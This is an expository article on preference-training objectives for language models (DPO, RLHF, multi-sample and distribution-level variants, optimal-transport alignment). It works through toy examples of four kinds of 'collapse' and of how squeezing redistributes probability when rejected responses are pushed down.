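# Instance-level and distribution-level preference objectives for language models, and self-generated responses as anchors against collapse

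## Preference training and what is meant by collapse

In preference training, developers adjust a language model using judgements about its responses. People, or another model used in their place, mark one response as better than another, and training makes responses like the better one more probable and responses like the worse one less probable. This stage usually follows pretraining on a very large body of text and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. The two best-known methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO).

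Both compare one response with another. A smaller family of methods compares whole sets of responses, such as the range of responses a model tends to give and a set that people rejected. *Negating Negatives* (Duan, Yi and colleagues, 2024) proposed the best-known of these methods, Distributional Dispreference Optimization (D2O), which learns from rejected responses alone and uses the model's own samples as anchors to avoid collapse. How useful these anchors are depends on what collapse means, and researchers use the word for at least four different things.

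### How a model assigns a probability to a response

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the network outputs a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The resulting probabilities are positive and sum to one. They depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same constant to every logit leaves them unchanged. If one token's probability falls, the total probability of the other tokens rises by the same amount.

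For a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$, the token probabilities multiply. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, write this as

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{k} \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y_{<k}$ for the tokens already written. The products get tiny. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-20}$, which is why the literature works with logarithms (here −44.6). The symbol $\pi$ stands for "policy", a term from reinforcement learning. In that vocabulary, as Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) explain in their survey of the field, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the language model is the policy that picks actions.

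Real response spaces are too large to write down, so much of what follows uses a toy model with one prompt and four possible responses, each with its own logit.

| Response | Kind | Probability | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | refusal | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| B | safe and helpful | 0.30 | −1.20 |
| C | harmful | 0.15 | −1.90 |
| D | gibberish | 0.05 | −3.00 |

### Measuring how far a policy has moved

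Most preference methods compare the policy with a reference model, a fixed copy that is usually the model as it stood before preference training. The standard measure of the gap between them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\left[\log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\right]$$

$\mathrm{KL}(P \| Q)$ is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. The order matters because the average is over samples from $P$. Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \| \pi_\theta)$, puts the reference first and penalises the policy for giving too little probability to responses the reference model produces. Reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \| \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, penalises the policy for putting probability where the reference puts little.

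With the toy model as the reference, a policy that always refuses has a reverse KL of $\log(1/0.50) = 0.69$, and one that always outputs gibberish has a reverse KL of $\log(1/0.05) = 3.00$. The forward KL is infinite for both, because both give the helpful answer zero probability. Reverse KL therefore distinguishes a dull model from a broken one, but its penalty for dullness is fairly small. Forward KL heavily penalizes the loss of any response.

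In practice, the direction of the KL divergence depends on where the samples come from, as Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training. Supervised fine-tuning on a fixed dataset minimises a forward KL to the data, while reinforcement learning with a KL penalty samples from the policy itself and minimises a reverse KL.

### From preferences to a loss

To learn from comparisons, one needs a model of how people make them. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which supposes that each response has a hidden score, its reward $r$, and that the chance of someone preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference:

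$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards of the two responses to the prompt $x$, and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. The response with the higher reward has a 73% chance if the gap is 1 and a 95% chance if the gap is 3.

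RLHF first fits a reward model to human comparisons under this assumption. It then trains the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Training maximizes the policy's reward on its own samples, minus β times its drift from the reference. The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only near the responses it learned from. Without it, Srivastava and Aggarwal note, a policy can degenerate into gibberish that exploits flaws in the reward. However, Lambert reports that recent training recipes for tool-using agents, including those for GLM-5 and for Kimi K2 through K3, have dropped the penalty.

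This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then divides by $Z(x)$ so the probabilities sum to one. If the helpful answer in the toy model has a reward of +1, the harmful one −1 and the other two 0, then with β = 1 the optimal probabilities are 0.35 for A (the refusal), 0.57 for B (the helpful answer) and 0.04 each for C and D. With β = 0.1, the helpful answer's probability rises to 99.99%. Refusal is exactly ten times as likely as gibberish at both values of β, because the two have equal rewards and so keep their ratio from the reference model.

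DPO removes the separate reward model. Solving the last equation for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response, depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when Bradley–Terry takes a difference of rewards. What remains is a loss on the policy directly, averaged over prompts with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$:

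$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each of the two terms inside is an implicit reward, written $\hat r_\theta$, and their difference is the margin. The gradient shows what a training step does:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]\Big]$$

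Training moves against the gradient, so the bracket on the right raises the preferred response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ is a weight that is large when the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly. It is one half at the start, when the policy and reference are the same, and falls below 0.05 by the time the reward margin reaches 3. The leading β scales the whole step.

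That weight matters a good deal. Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one without the weight. On summarisation prompts, the resulting model repeated the word "when" over and over.

In the toy model, with B preferred to C, each DPO step raises B's logit and lowers C's by the same amount, leaving the other two unchanged. Once each has moved by 1, the probabilities match those of the β = 1 optimum above. If the data always favour B, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, however large the margin gets. The loss doesn't determine how probable either response should be in absolute terms.

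The responses in a pair are on-policy if the current policy has just produced them and off-policy otherwise, whether people or another model wrote them. Data can also start on-policy and become off-policy. In the original DPO pipeline, for example, developers sample pairs once from the starting model, so the data go off-policy as soon as training changes the model. When the pairs come from a public dataset and the model that produced them is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses to narrow the mismatch between the two models.

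### Four things called collapse

**Catastrophic collapse** is the rapid loss of general ability, often ending in gibberish. The name comes from *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a study of unlearning, the attempt to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. They tested Llama-2-7B-chat on TOFU, a benchmark of question-and-answer pairs covering 200 invented authors. The baseline method, gradient ascent, lowers the probability of the text to be forgotten. When the target was 1% of the authors, forgetting was best at the sixth gradient step and then got drastically worse. They measured the damage with a score for general ability and the KL divergence from the initial model, and also read the outputs. When the target was 5%, the ability score quickly dropped to zero as the divergence rose sharply. Duan and colleagues call the same failure catastrophic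 unlearning. In the toy model, it would be D rising towards 1.

Razin and colleagues say that **likelihood displacement** has occurred when training reduces the loss on a preference dataset but also lowers the average log-probability of the preferred responses. This can happen under DPO because its loss depends only on the margin between the two responses, so both can become less likely as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. The displacement is benign if the probability goes to responses about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones, even if the model remains fluent. When Razin and colleagues trained the small model OLMo-1B on single prompts to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. In the larger Llama-3-8B-Instruct, preference training meant to teach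 the model to refuse unsafe requests cut its refusal rate on one benchmark from 74.4% to 33.4%.

The margin alone does not show this, so the preferred responses' probabilities have to be logged separately. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, trained the 410-million-parameter model Pythia on human preference data and got a healthy-looking margin of 14.45 log units. But the rejected responses had lost 26.35 log units and the preferred ones 11.90, which made the preferred responses nearly 150,000 times less likely. The toy model cannot reproduce this effect, because a DPO step on B and C always raises B when each response has its own logit. In a real network, responses share parameters, and Razin and colleagues trace displacement to that overlap.

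**Narrowing** is a loss of diversity as probability concentrates on a few responses. It can be measured by sampling many responses to the same prompt and comparing them. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 responses per prompt from successive checkpoints of the open model Olmo 3, across 15 tasks, and computed the average distance between the responses' embeddings, which represent their meanings. In the version trained for direct answers, supervised fine-tuning removed 38% of the base model's diversity and DPO a further 23%. In the version trained to reason at length, fine-tuning removed 62% and DPO only 4%, apparently because little was left to remove. These results suggest that narrowing should not be attributed to preference training alone.

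Whether diversity falls also depends on how it is measured. On story-writing prompts, the reasoning version's vocabulary became much more varied while its stories became more similar in meaning. Those stories also beat the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, so a less diverse model may well be better in other respects. Some diversity is lost because wrong answers disappear. On one coding benchmark, only 38% of the lost diversity was among correct solutions, compared with 83% on an instruction-following test. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are instead more diverse than the text they should match, depending on the model and dataset.

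In the press, **model collapse** usually means degradation over generations of models, each trained on text from the one before. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, distinguish an early form, in which rare content disappears, from a late form, in which the output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has far less variety. Finite sampling alone is enough to start the collapse. If we draw ten responses from the toy model, there is a 60% chance that none is D. A new model fitted to those ten would give D zero probability, and no later generation could recover it. Losing D matters little because it is gibberish, but the same thing happens to B about 3% of the time. Their experiments with OPT-125m, a small language model, measured perplexity on the original human text, which is roughly how poorly the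 model predicts that text. Training on generated text alone raised perplexity by 20 to 28 points, but when 10% of the original data was kept, the increase was small.

### Remedies that do not carry over

A fix for one of these failures may do nothing for another. DPO's weight prevents the gibberish that unlikelihood training produces, but it doesn't prevent likelihood displacement. Keeping human-written data in the mix helps against model collapse across generations, but displacement occurs even when a model is trained on a fixed preference dataset, without successive generations training on the previous one's output.

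The KL penalty is more contested. Rafailov and colleagues say it preserves diversity and keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) argues that it reduces diversity by letting majority preferences crowd out the rest. To see how this follows from the equations above, suppose 80% of people prefer one answer to another and the reference model gives the two equal probability. Bradley–Terry then implies a reward gap of log 4, and with β = 0.1 the optimal policy favours the majority's answer by $4^{10}$, or about a million to one. The paper proposes splitting the KL term into an entropy part, which rewards variety, and a cross-entropy part, which ties the policy to the reference, and weighting them separately.

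These claims conflict less than they seem to. A larger β would have kept more of the minority's answer, so a stronger penalty does preserve more diversity than a weaker one, but the values of β in common use are small. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that coverage depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and on the scale of the rewards relative to the reference probabilities, and that switching from reverse to forward KL does not by itself produce a diverse policy. With common settings, the optimal policy is itself narrow, so even a perfect optimiser will produce a narrow policy.

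Self-generated anchors deserve the same scrutiny. Duan and colleagues propose them as a remedy for catastrophic collapse, but this means training a model on its own output, which is also how models lost rare content in experiments by Shumailov and colleagues.

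## Comparing single responses, groups and whole distributions

Duan and colleagues call D2O distributional because its loss compares the average reward of the model's own samples with the average reward of rejected responses. Other researchers use the same word for quite different objectives. These objectives can rank two models differently even when they assign the same reward to every response, so a claim about "distribution-level" training is hard to interpret without knowing which objective it refers to.

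### Pairwise losses and losses over lists

DPO, the standard instance-level objective, applies the preference model to one pair of responses at a time and then averages the losses.

A loss can involve many responses and still concern individual ones. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HPS*, contrast one preferred response $y_1$ with several rejected ones:

$$-\log \frac{e^{\hat r(y_1)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\hat r(y_i)}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\hat r(y_1) - \log \sum_{i=2}^{n} e^{\hat r(y_i)}\Big)$$

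The right-hand side summarizes the rejected responses with a soft maximum, which depends mostly on the highest reward among them. If three rejected responses have rewards of 0, 0 and −10, their soft maximum is 0.69 and their mean is −3.3. The loss therefore measures whether the best response has a higher reward than the highest-scoring rejected ones. HPS (Hard Preference Sampling) gives those high-scoring rejected responses extra weight, using scores from a separate reward model. To save computing time, it samples only one rejected response per training step, so it goes back to comparing pairs.

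On HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness, HPS training gave Llama-3-8B a log-ratio margin of 2.72, compared with 0.35 for DPO. But an independent reward model scored the two models' responses almost identically, at 0.430 and 0.431. Twenty human raters judged answers to 30 questions and gave HPS 3.93 out of 5 and DPO 3.82. The difference was bigger when a larger language model judged the responses, with HPS winning 59% of comparisons against DPO and losing 14%.

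### Averaging rewards before comparing them

Moving the averages inside the logistic function turns the pairwise loss into a distribution-level one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mean}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim G_w}\big[\hat r(y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim G_l}\big[\hat r(y)\big]\Big)$$

Here $G_w$ and $G_l$ are the preferred and rejected sets of responses to the same prompt. D2O has this form, with self-generated responses in the first set. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) derives the form from DPO by treating preferences as comparisons between whole sets. If a model produces the responses independently, the probability of a set is the product of their probabilities. Wang and colleagues use the geometric mean instead, so that the size of the set doesn't matter. The logarithm of this mean is the average log-probability. The resulting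 method, multi-sample DPO (mDPO), is the same as ordinary DPO when each set contains one response.

The reward of a set is thus an average of separate contributions, regardless of how the responses relate to one another. Ten copies of one joke score the same as ten different jokes with the same average reward. If developers want variety, it has to come from the data, for instance from preference pairs in which the preferred set is the more varied one.

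### The chance of winning a comparison

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, do without rewards. They train a preference model $\mathcal{P}(y \succ y')$ that takes two responses and estimates how likely a random person is to prefer the first. The preference between two policies is then

$$\mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi'}\big[\mathcal{P}(y \succ y')\big]$$

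This approach resembles DPO in that it compares single responses first and averages later. But it ranks whole policies, and it averages the probability of winning rather than its logarithm. The goal is a policy that no rival beats more than half the time, which is a Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies. Adding a KL penalty for both players makes the equilibrium unique. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies this penalised solution with the quantal response equilibrium.

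The equilibrium can be a mixture of responses. In one of Munos and colleagues' examples, three kinds of people are equally common, and each kind has one strict preference among three responses: the second over the first, the first over the third, or the third over the second. Across the population, these preferences form a cycle in which each response beats the next two-thirds of the time. The Nash policy gives each response a third of the time. A policy that maximises a fitted reward need not mix, and if one kind of person becomes slightly rarer, it switches to a single response.

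Policies can also beat each other in a cycle even when the individual responses have a clear order. Suppose policy A draws its score uniformly at random from {2, 4, 9}, B from {1, 6, 8} and C from {3, 5, 7}, and the higher score always wins. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. All three have a mean score of 5, so an objective based on mean scores rates them equally.

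Mean reward and the chance of winning can disagree even when preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model. Munos and colleagues take three responses with rewards of 0, log 9 and log 2. A policy that gives the first response two-thirds of the time and the second one-third has a mean reward of 0.73. A policy that always gives the third has a mean reward of 0.69, yet it beats the first policy with probability 50/99. If any policy were allowed, both criteria would select the response with reward log 9. They can disagree when something limits the choice of policy, as a KL penalty does in practice.

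In their summarisation experiments, Munos and colleagues trained models against an opponent partway between the current policy and the reference model. The best of these models beat an RLHF baseline in 60% of comparisons judged by a large language model. They warn that this doesn't show their method is better, because it used a preference model while the baseline used a reward model, and the two may differ in quality.

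Winning comparisons is also not the same as being useful, because a comparison records which response someone prefers but not by how much. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measure the gap as distortion, the ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility of the learned policy. They build on a result by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang that, with enough data, Nash learning has a worst-case distortion of

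$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{e^{\beta}+1}{e^{\beta}-1}$$

In this formula, β measures how reliably people choose the response with the higher utility, on a utility scale from 0 to 1. The distortion is at most 1.08 when β is 1 but can reach 5 when β is 10, because near-certain choices show which response has the higher utility but almost nothing about how much higher. No method that learns from one comparison per person can guarantee a lower distortion when everyone receives the same policy. Giving different groups different policies can lower it. In an experiment with human ratings of four coffees, this cut the distortion of the worst-served group from 1.28 to 1.08.

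### Being better at every quantile

A stricter requirement is that one reward distribution should beat another at every level, from the worst responses to the best. Let $Q_Z(t)$ be the quantile function of $Z$, the value below which a fraction $t$ of its outcomes fall. Then $U$ has first-order stochastic dominance over $V$ if

$$Q_U(t) \ge Q_V(t) \quad \text{for every } t \in [0,1]$$

If one policy's rewards dominate another's, its mean reward is at least as high and it has at least an even chance of winning a Bradley–Terry comparison. But a policy can meet either of these conditions without dominating.

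*Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) builds a training method on this idea, Alignment via Optimal Transport (AOT). The unpaired version compares the log-ratios $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ of all preferred responses with those of all rejected ones, regardless of prompt. The paired version takes the gap in log-probability between the preferred and rejected response to each prompt, and requires the gaps under the policy to dominate those under the reference model.

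Dominance either holds or fails, which gives gradient descent nothing to work with. Melnyk and colleagues therefore minimise a smooth penalty on the quantile gaps:

$$\int_0^1 h\big(Q_U(t) - Q_V(t)\big)\,dt, \qquad \text{for example } h(z) = \log\big(1 + e^{-\beta z}\big)$$

This example of $h$ is DPO's own logistic loss. For any convex $h$, the integral equals the lowest total cost of matching outcomes of $U$ to outcomes of $V$ when matching $u$ with $v$ costs $h(u-v)$. Matching problems of this kind are the subject of optimal transport. They are hard in general, but in one dimension they have closed-form solutions, as Nguyen (2025), in *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport*, explains. With $n$ samples on each side, one sorts both lists and matches the smallest with the smallest, the next with the next, and so on:

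$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h\big(u_{(i)} - v_{(i)}\big)$$

At each training step the program sorts the log-ratios and then computes the gradient with the matching held fixed.

Sorting discards the link between a response and its prompt. Suppose the preferred responses to three prompts have log-ratios of 2, −1 and 0.5, and the rejected responses to the same prompts have −2, 0 and 1. If we compare them prompt by prompt, as in DPO, two of the three pairs are in the wrong order. After sorting, the lists are −1, 0.5, 2 and −2, 0, 1, and every gap is positive. A model can therefore satisfy the unpaired criterion while ranking most individual pairs wrongly.

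When Melnyk and colleagues trained Merlinite-7B on the UltraFeedback preference data in 2024, unpaired AOT raised its score on AlpacaEval, a benchmark judged by GPT-4, from 17.1 to 31.3. Paired AOT reached 29.9 and DPO 27.4. The methods differed little on six other benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic. Larger batches improved performance, as expected for a method that estimates whole distributions from each batch. The resulting model was among the best with 7 billion parameters at the time. The approach has remained in use, and Nguyen's survey includes preference alignment for language models among the applications it lists.

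### Matching a stated target

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, start from a description of what the model's output as a whole should look like. They define features $\phi_i(x)$ of a text, such as whether it mentions a woman, and require each feature to have a given average $\bar\mu_i$. An average of 1 constrains every single text, but an average of 0.5 constrains only the collection. Among all distributions that meet the requirements, their method, Generation with Distributional Control, selects the one closest to the original model $a$:

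$$p = \arg\min_{c\,:\,\mathbb{E}_c[\phi_i] = \bar\mu_i} \mathrm{KL}(c \,\|\, a), \qquad p(x) \propto a(x)\, e^{\sum_i \lambda_i \phi_i(x)}$$

The solution has the same form as the optimal RLHF policy, with $\sum_i \lambda_i\phi_i$ in place of $r/\beta$. Khalifa and colleagues fix the proportions and solve for the multipliers $\lambda_i$, whereas RLHF developers fix the rewards without setting the proportions directly. To find the multipliers, they sample texts from the original model, reweight them, and adjust $\lambda_i$ until the weighted averages match the target proportions. They then train a policy to imitate $p$ by minimising $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which penalises the policy for missing parts of $p$.

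One of their experiments compared training a model to maximise a function with training it to match the same function. The goal was very positive text, and the function was $a(x)$ multiplied by a classifier's verdict. The model trained to match the function produced varied text, while the one trained to maximise it as a reward produced the same sentence, about supporting local journalism, in all 10,000 samples. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty fell in between, with two sentences making up 80% of the samples.

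Training can move a model toward a target distribution without reaching it. Khalifa and colleagues started with a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies, which wrote about women 7% of the time. Training with a target of 50% raised this to about 36%. When they set targets of 40% scientists and 40% artists, the share of scientists rose from 1.5% to about 20%, and the share of artists rose from about 10% to 32%.

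### Usually better, occasionally terrible

Two small cases show where the criteria differ. In the first, 99% of policy P's responses receive a reward of +1 and the remaining 1% receive −99, while every response from policy Q receives 0.

| Criterion | P against Q |
|---|---|
| Mean reward | Tie, at 0 |
| Chance of winning a Bradley–Terry comparison | P wins 72% |
| Stochastic dominance | Neither dominates |
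| Average pairwise DPO loss (β already in the rewards) | 1.30, whichever policy is labelled preferred |

The 72% is 0.99 × σ(1), because P almost never wins with its bad response. Neither distribution dominates, because P's lowest 1% lies far below Q's, while Q's other 99% lies below P's. The pairwise loss ties because reversing the label on a pair with margin $m$ changes its loss by exactly $m$, so the average change is the difference in mean reward, which is zero here. Comparisons based on average log-loss therefore follow the mean reward, unlike those based on average win probability.

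The right verdict depends on what the −99 represents. P may well be the better assistant if it is a dull answer scored on an exaggerated scale, but few people would choose P if it is a recipe for a weapon. P would still win 72% of comparisons even if the bad response scored −9,999. The mean would reflect that change, but only if training includes the bad response, and five samples from P contain no bad response 95% of the time. Matching a target cannot be used to compare P and Q until someone specifies the target. If the target is that no response should be dangerous, only Q meets it.

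### Choosing a random digit

In the second case, a model must give a random digit. No single digit is better than another, but a uniform set of answers is better than one that is mostly sevens. People who compare single digits can only choose at random, so every policy has the same mean reward and an even chance of beating any other. So a model that always answers 7 ties with a perfect random generator. Under a KL penalty, the best policy is then the reference model, with any bias it already has toward certain digits.

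Distribution matching solves the problem directly. Suppose the model answers 7 in 37% of cases and each other digit in 7%. If the target is 10% for every digit, the multiplier is 0.27 for the probability of 7 and 1.43 for each of the others, and this solution is unique.

Labels on whole sets can also supply the missing information, since a judge can prefer a uniform set to a skewed one. But the averaged loss does not have the uniform distribution as its optimum. Take uniform preferred sets and rejected sets that follow the model's habit. The expected margin is β times

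$$0.03 \sum_{i \ne 7} \log \frac{\pi_i}{0.07} \;-\; 0.27 \log \frac{\pi_7}{0.37}$$

where each coefficient is the difference between a digit's share of the preferred and rejected sets. A uniform policy has a margin of 0.45β. A policy that answers 7 only 1% of the time has a margin of 1.10β and therefore a lower loss, and the margin grows without limit as the probability of 7 approaches zero.

Pairwise DPO does better on this count. If it trains on pairs drawn at random from the same two sets, its optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,(p_w/p_l)^{1/\beta}$, where $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the digit's shares of the preferred and rejected sets. This is exactly uniform at β = 1, but at the small values of β in common use it also overshoots, leaving 7 with almost no probability. Neither loss reliably leads to a uniform policy, and the result depends on when training stops and on any other terms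 in the loss.

### Multi-sample DPO and IPO in practice

Wang and colleagues apply the same averaging to Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that replaces the logistic loss with a squared distance from a fixed margin. Their multi-sample version (mIPO) is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mIPO}} = \left(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim G_w}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim G_l}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

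where τ sets the target. Because the loss rises again beyond the target margin, mIPO does not reward endless growth, although many different distributions can share the same margin.

In practice a developer has only $k$ responses per set and must replace the expectations with sample averages. For mDPO this makes the estimated loss too high on average, because $-\log\sigma$ is convex. An error that lowers the margin raises the loss more than an equal error in the other direction reduces it. For policies P and Q, with P's responses as the preferred set and rewards as given, the true averaged loss is 0.69, while the expected estimate is 1.30 with one response per set, 1.25 with five and 0.80 with a hundred. When rare responses matter this much, a small group gives nearly the same loss as a pair.

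For mIPO an exact correction exists. The expected square of a noisy quantity exceeds the square of its expectation by its variance, and the responses themselves provide an estimate of that variance. The corrected loss is

$$\left(\hat m - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2 - \frac{\hat s_w^2}{k} - \frac{\hat s_l^2}{k}$$

where $\hat m$ is the difference between the two sample averages and $\hat s_w^2$ and $\hat s_l^2$ are the sample variances, which require at least two responses per set. The same algebra shows how IPO and mIPO differ. If the pairs are independent draws from the two sets, ordinary IPO equals the distribution-level loss plus the variance of the log-ratios in both sets, so it also penalises uneven rewards within a set. In a simulation by Wang and colleagues, the correction reduced the error for small $k$ and made little difference for large $k$.

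Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to pick integers uniformly from short intervals, using about 3,000 pairs of uniform and non-uniform groups. They then compared the entropy of the models' distributions on 100 test prompts. The mIPO model had higher entropy than the IPO model on 95% of prompts, and the mDPO model had higher entropy than the DPO model on 80%. Each of the four had higher entropy than a model trained with plain fine-tuning on at least 98% of prompts.

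Every preference loss in this experiment, including the single-sample ones, had an extra term that raises the likelihood of the preferred numbers, because without it the models tended to give numbers outside the interval. Since the preferred numbers are uniform, the uniform distribution minimizes that term on its own. The term may explain part of why the policies did not overshoot, but it cannot explain the whole gain, given how badly plain fine-tuning did.

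For each of more than 8,000 fiction prompts, Wang and colleagues built a preferred set of stories and a rejected set. Llama-3-8B wrote the preferred stories, with instructions to use five different genres, and the older Llama-2-7B wrote the rejected ones without those instructions. After training, the researchers measured the KL divergence between the genre distribution of the new stories and a uniform distribution, where a lower value means a more even mix. GPT-4o scored writing quality out of 14.

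| Training | Divergence from even genres | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.170 | 10.57 |
| mDPO, 3 responses | 0.126 | 10.67 |
| mDPO, 5 responses | 0.142 | 11.48 |
| IPO | 0.125 | 10.62 |
| mIPO, 3 responses | 0.094 | 11.19 |
| mIPO, 5 responses | 0.050 | 10.81 |

Every multi-sample model beat its single-sample counterpart on both measures, though five responses were not always better than three. The comparison is somewhat confounded because the baselines trained on one response from each set and the multi-sample models trained on three or five, which gave the multi-sample models more stories and genres per prompt. A fairer baseline would have trained on the same responses split into pairs.

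**Noisy labels.** Averaging may also help when single labels are unreliable. Wang and colleagues generated responses with Llama-3-70B and Llama-3-8B and marked everything from the larger model as preferred, although the smaller one sometimes writes the better answer. If quality is normally distributed and the average gap is half a standard deviation, the larger model's response is better in 64% of random pairs, and its average is higher in 79% of comparisons between groups of five. Consistent with this, win rates generally rose with group size, although mIPO got worse at five.

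To test the explanation, they had GPT-4o label the groups in a fifth of the data. Groups of two and three both beat single responses with the original labels, but with GPT-4o's cleaner labels only groups of two kept an advantage, and it was slight. Models trained on the original labels did clearly worse than those trained on GPT-4o's, and larger groups narrowed this gap without closing it. On this evidence, a developer who wants better answers in general gains more from accurate labels than from comparing groups.

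## Why pushing down rejected responses can damage a model

Probabilities sum to one, so training that makes a rejected response less likely must make other responses more likely. A loss on rejected responses alone doesn't specify which ones. That depends on the softmax function and on how the network shares its parameters between responses.

### Where the lost probability goes

Suppose people have rejected only C, the harmful response in the toy model, and training simply minimises log π(C). Differentiating the softmax gives the change in each logit for a step of size η:

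$$\Delta z_i = \eta\,\big(\pi_i - \mathbb{1}[i = C]\big)$$

The logit of the rejected response, C, falls by η(1 − π(C)). Every other response's logit rises in proportion to that response's current probability. With η = 1, the first step adds 0.50 to the logit of A (the refusal), 0.30 to that of B (the helpful answer) and 0.05 to that of D (gibberish). The most likely remaining response gains the most, which raises its probability and makes its next gain larger.

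| | A: refusal | B: helpful | C: harmful | D: gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| After 1 step | 61% | 30% | 5% | 4% |
| After 3 steps | 80% | 18% | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| After 5 steps | 94% | 5% | 0.007% | 0.3% |
| C's share spread in proportion | 59% | 35% | 0% | 6% |

After five steps, the helpful answer has lost more than four-fifths of its probability, although nobody rejected it. For a small step, the log-probability of a response other than C changes by

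$$\Delta \log \pi_i \approx \eta\,\Big(\pi_i + \pi_C - \sum_j \pi_j^2\Big)$$

so a response gains only if its probability exceeds $\sum_j \pi_j^2 - \pi_C$. This threshold is 0.215 at the start, which both A and B exceed. After one step it is 0.42, and only A does.

Removing a small amount of probability can still shift the distribution a lot. D starts at only 5%, but five steps against it raise A to 93%, compared with 53% if D's share were spread in proportion. In either case the model ends up refusing nearly everything. This narrowing doesn't explain why some models produce gibberish, because D loses probability too.

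### The squeezing effect

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) call this concentration the squeezing effect. For logistic regression with a softmax output, they prove that a training step against one label lowers that label's probability and raises the probability of the most likely other label. Most of the remaining labels tend to lose probability when the distribution is already concentrated, and the effect is stronger when the rejected label was already unlikely. Both conditions are common in off-policy preference training, because pretrained models make concentrated predictions and often give low probability to responses that other models or people wrote.

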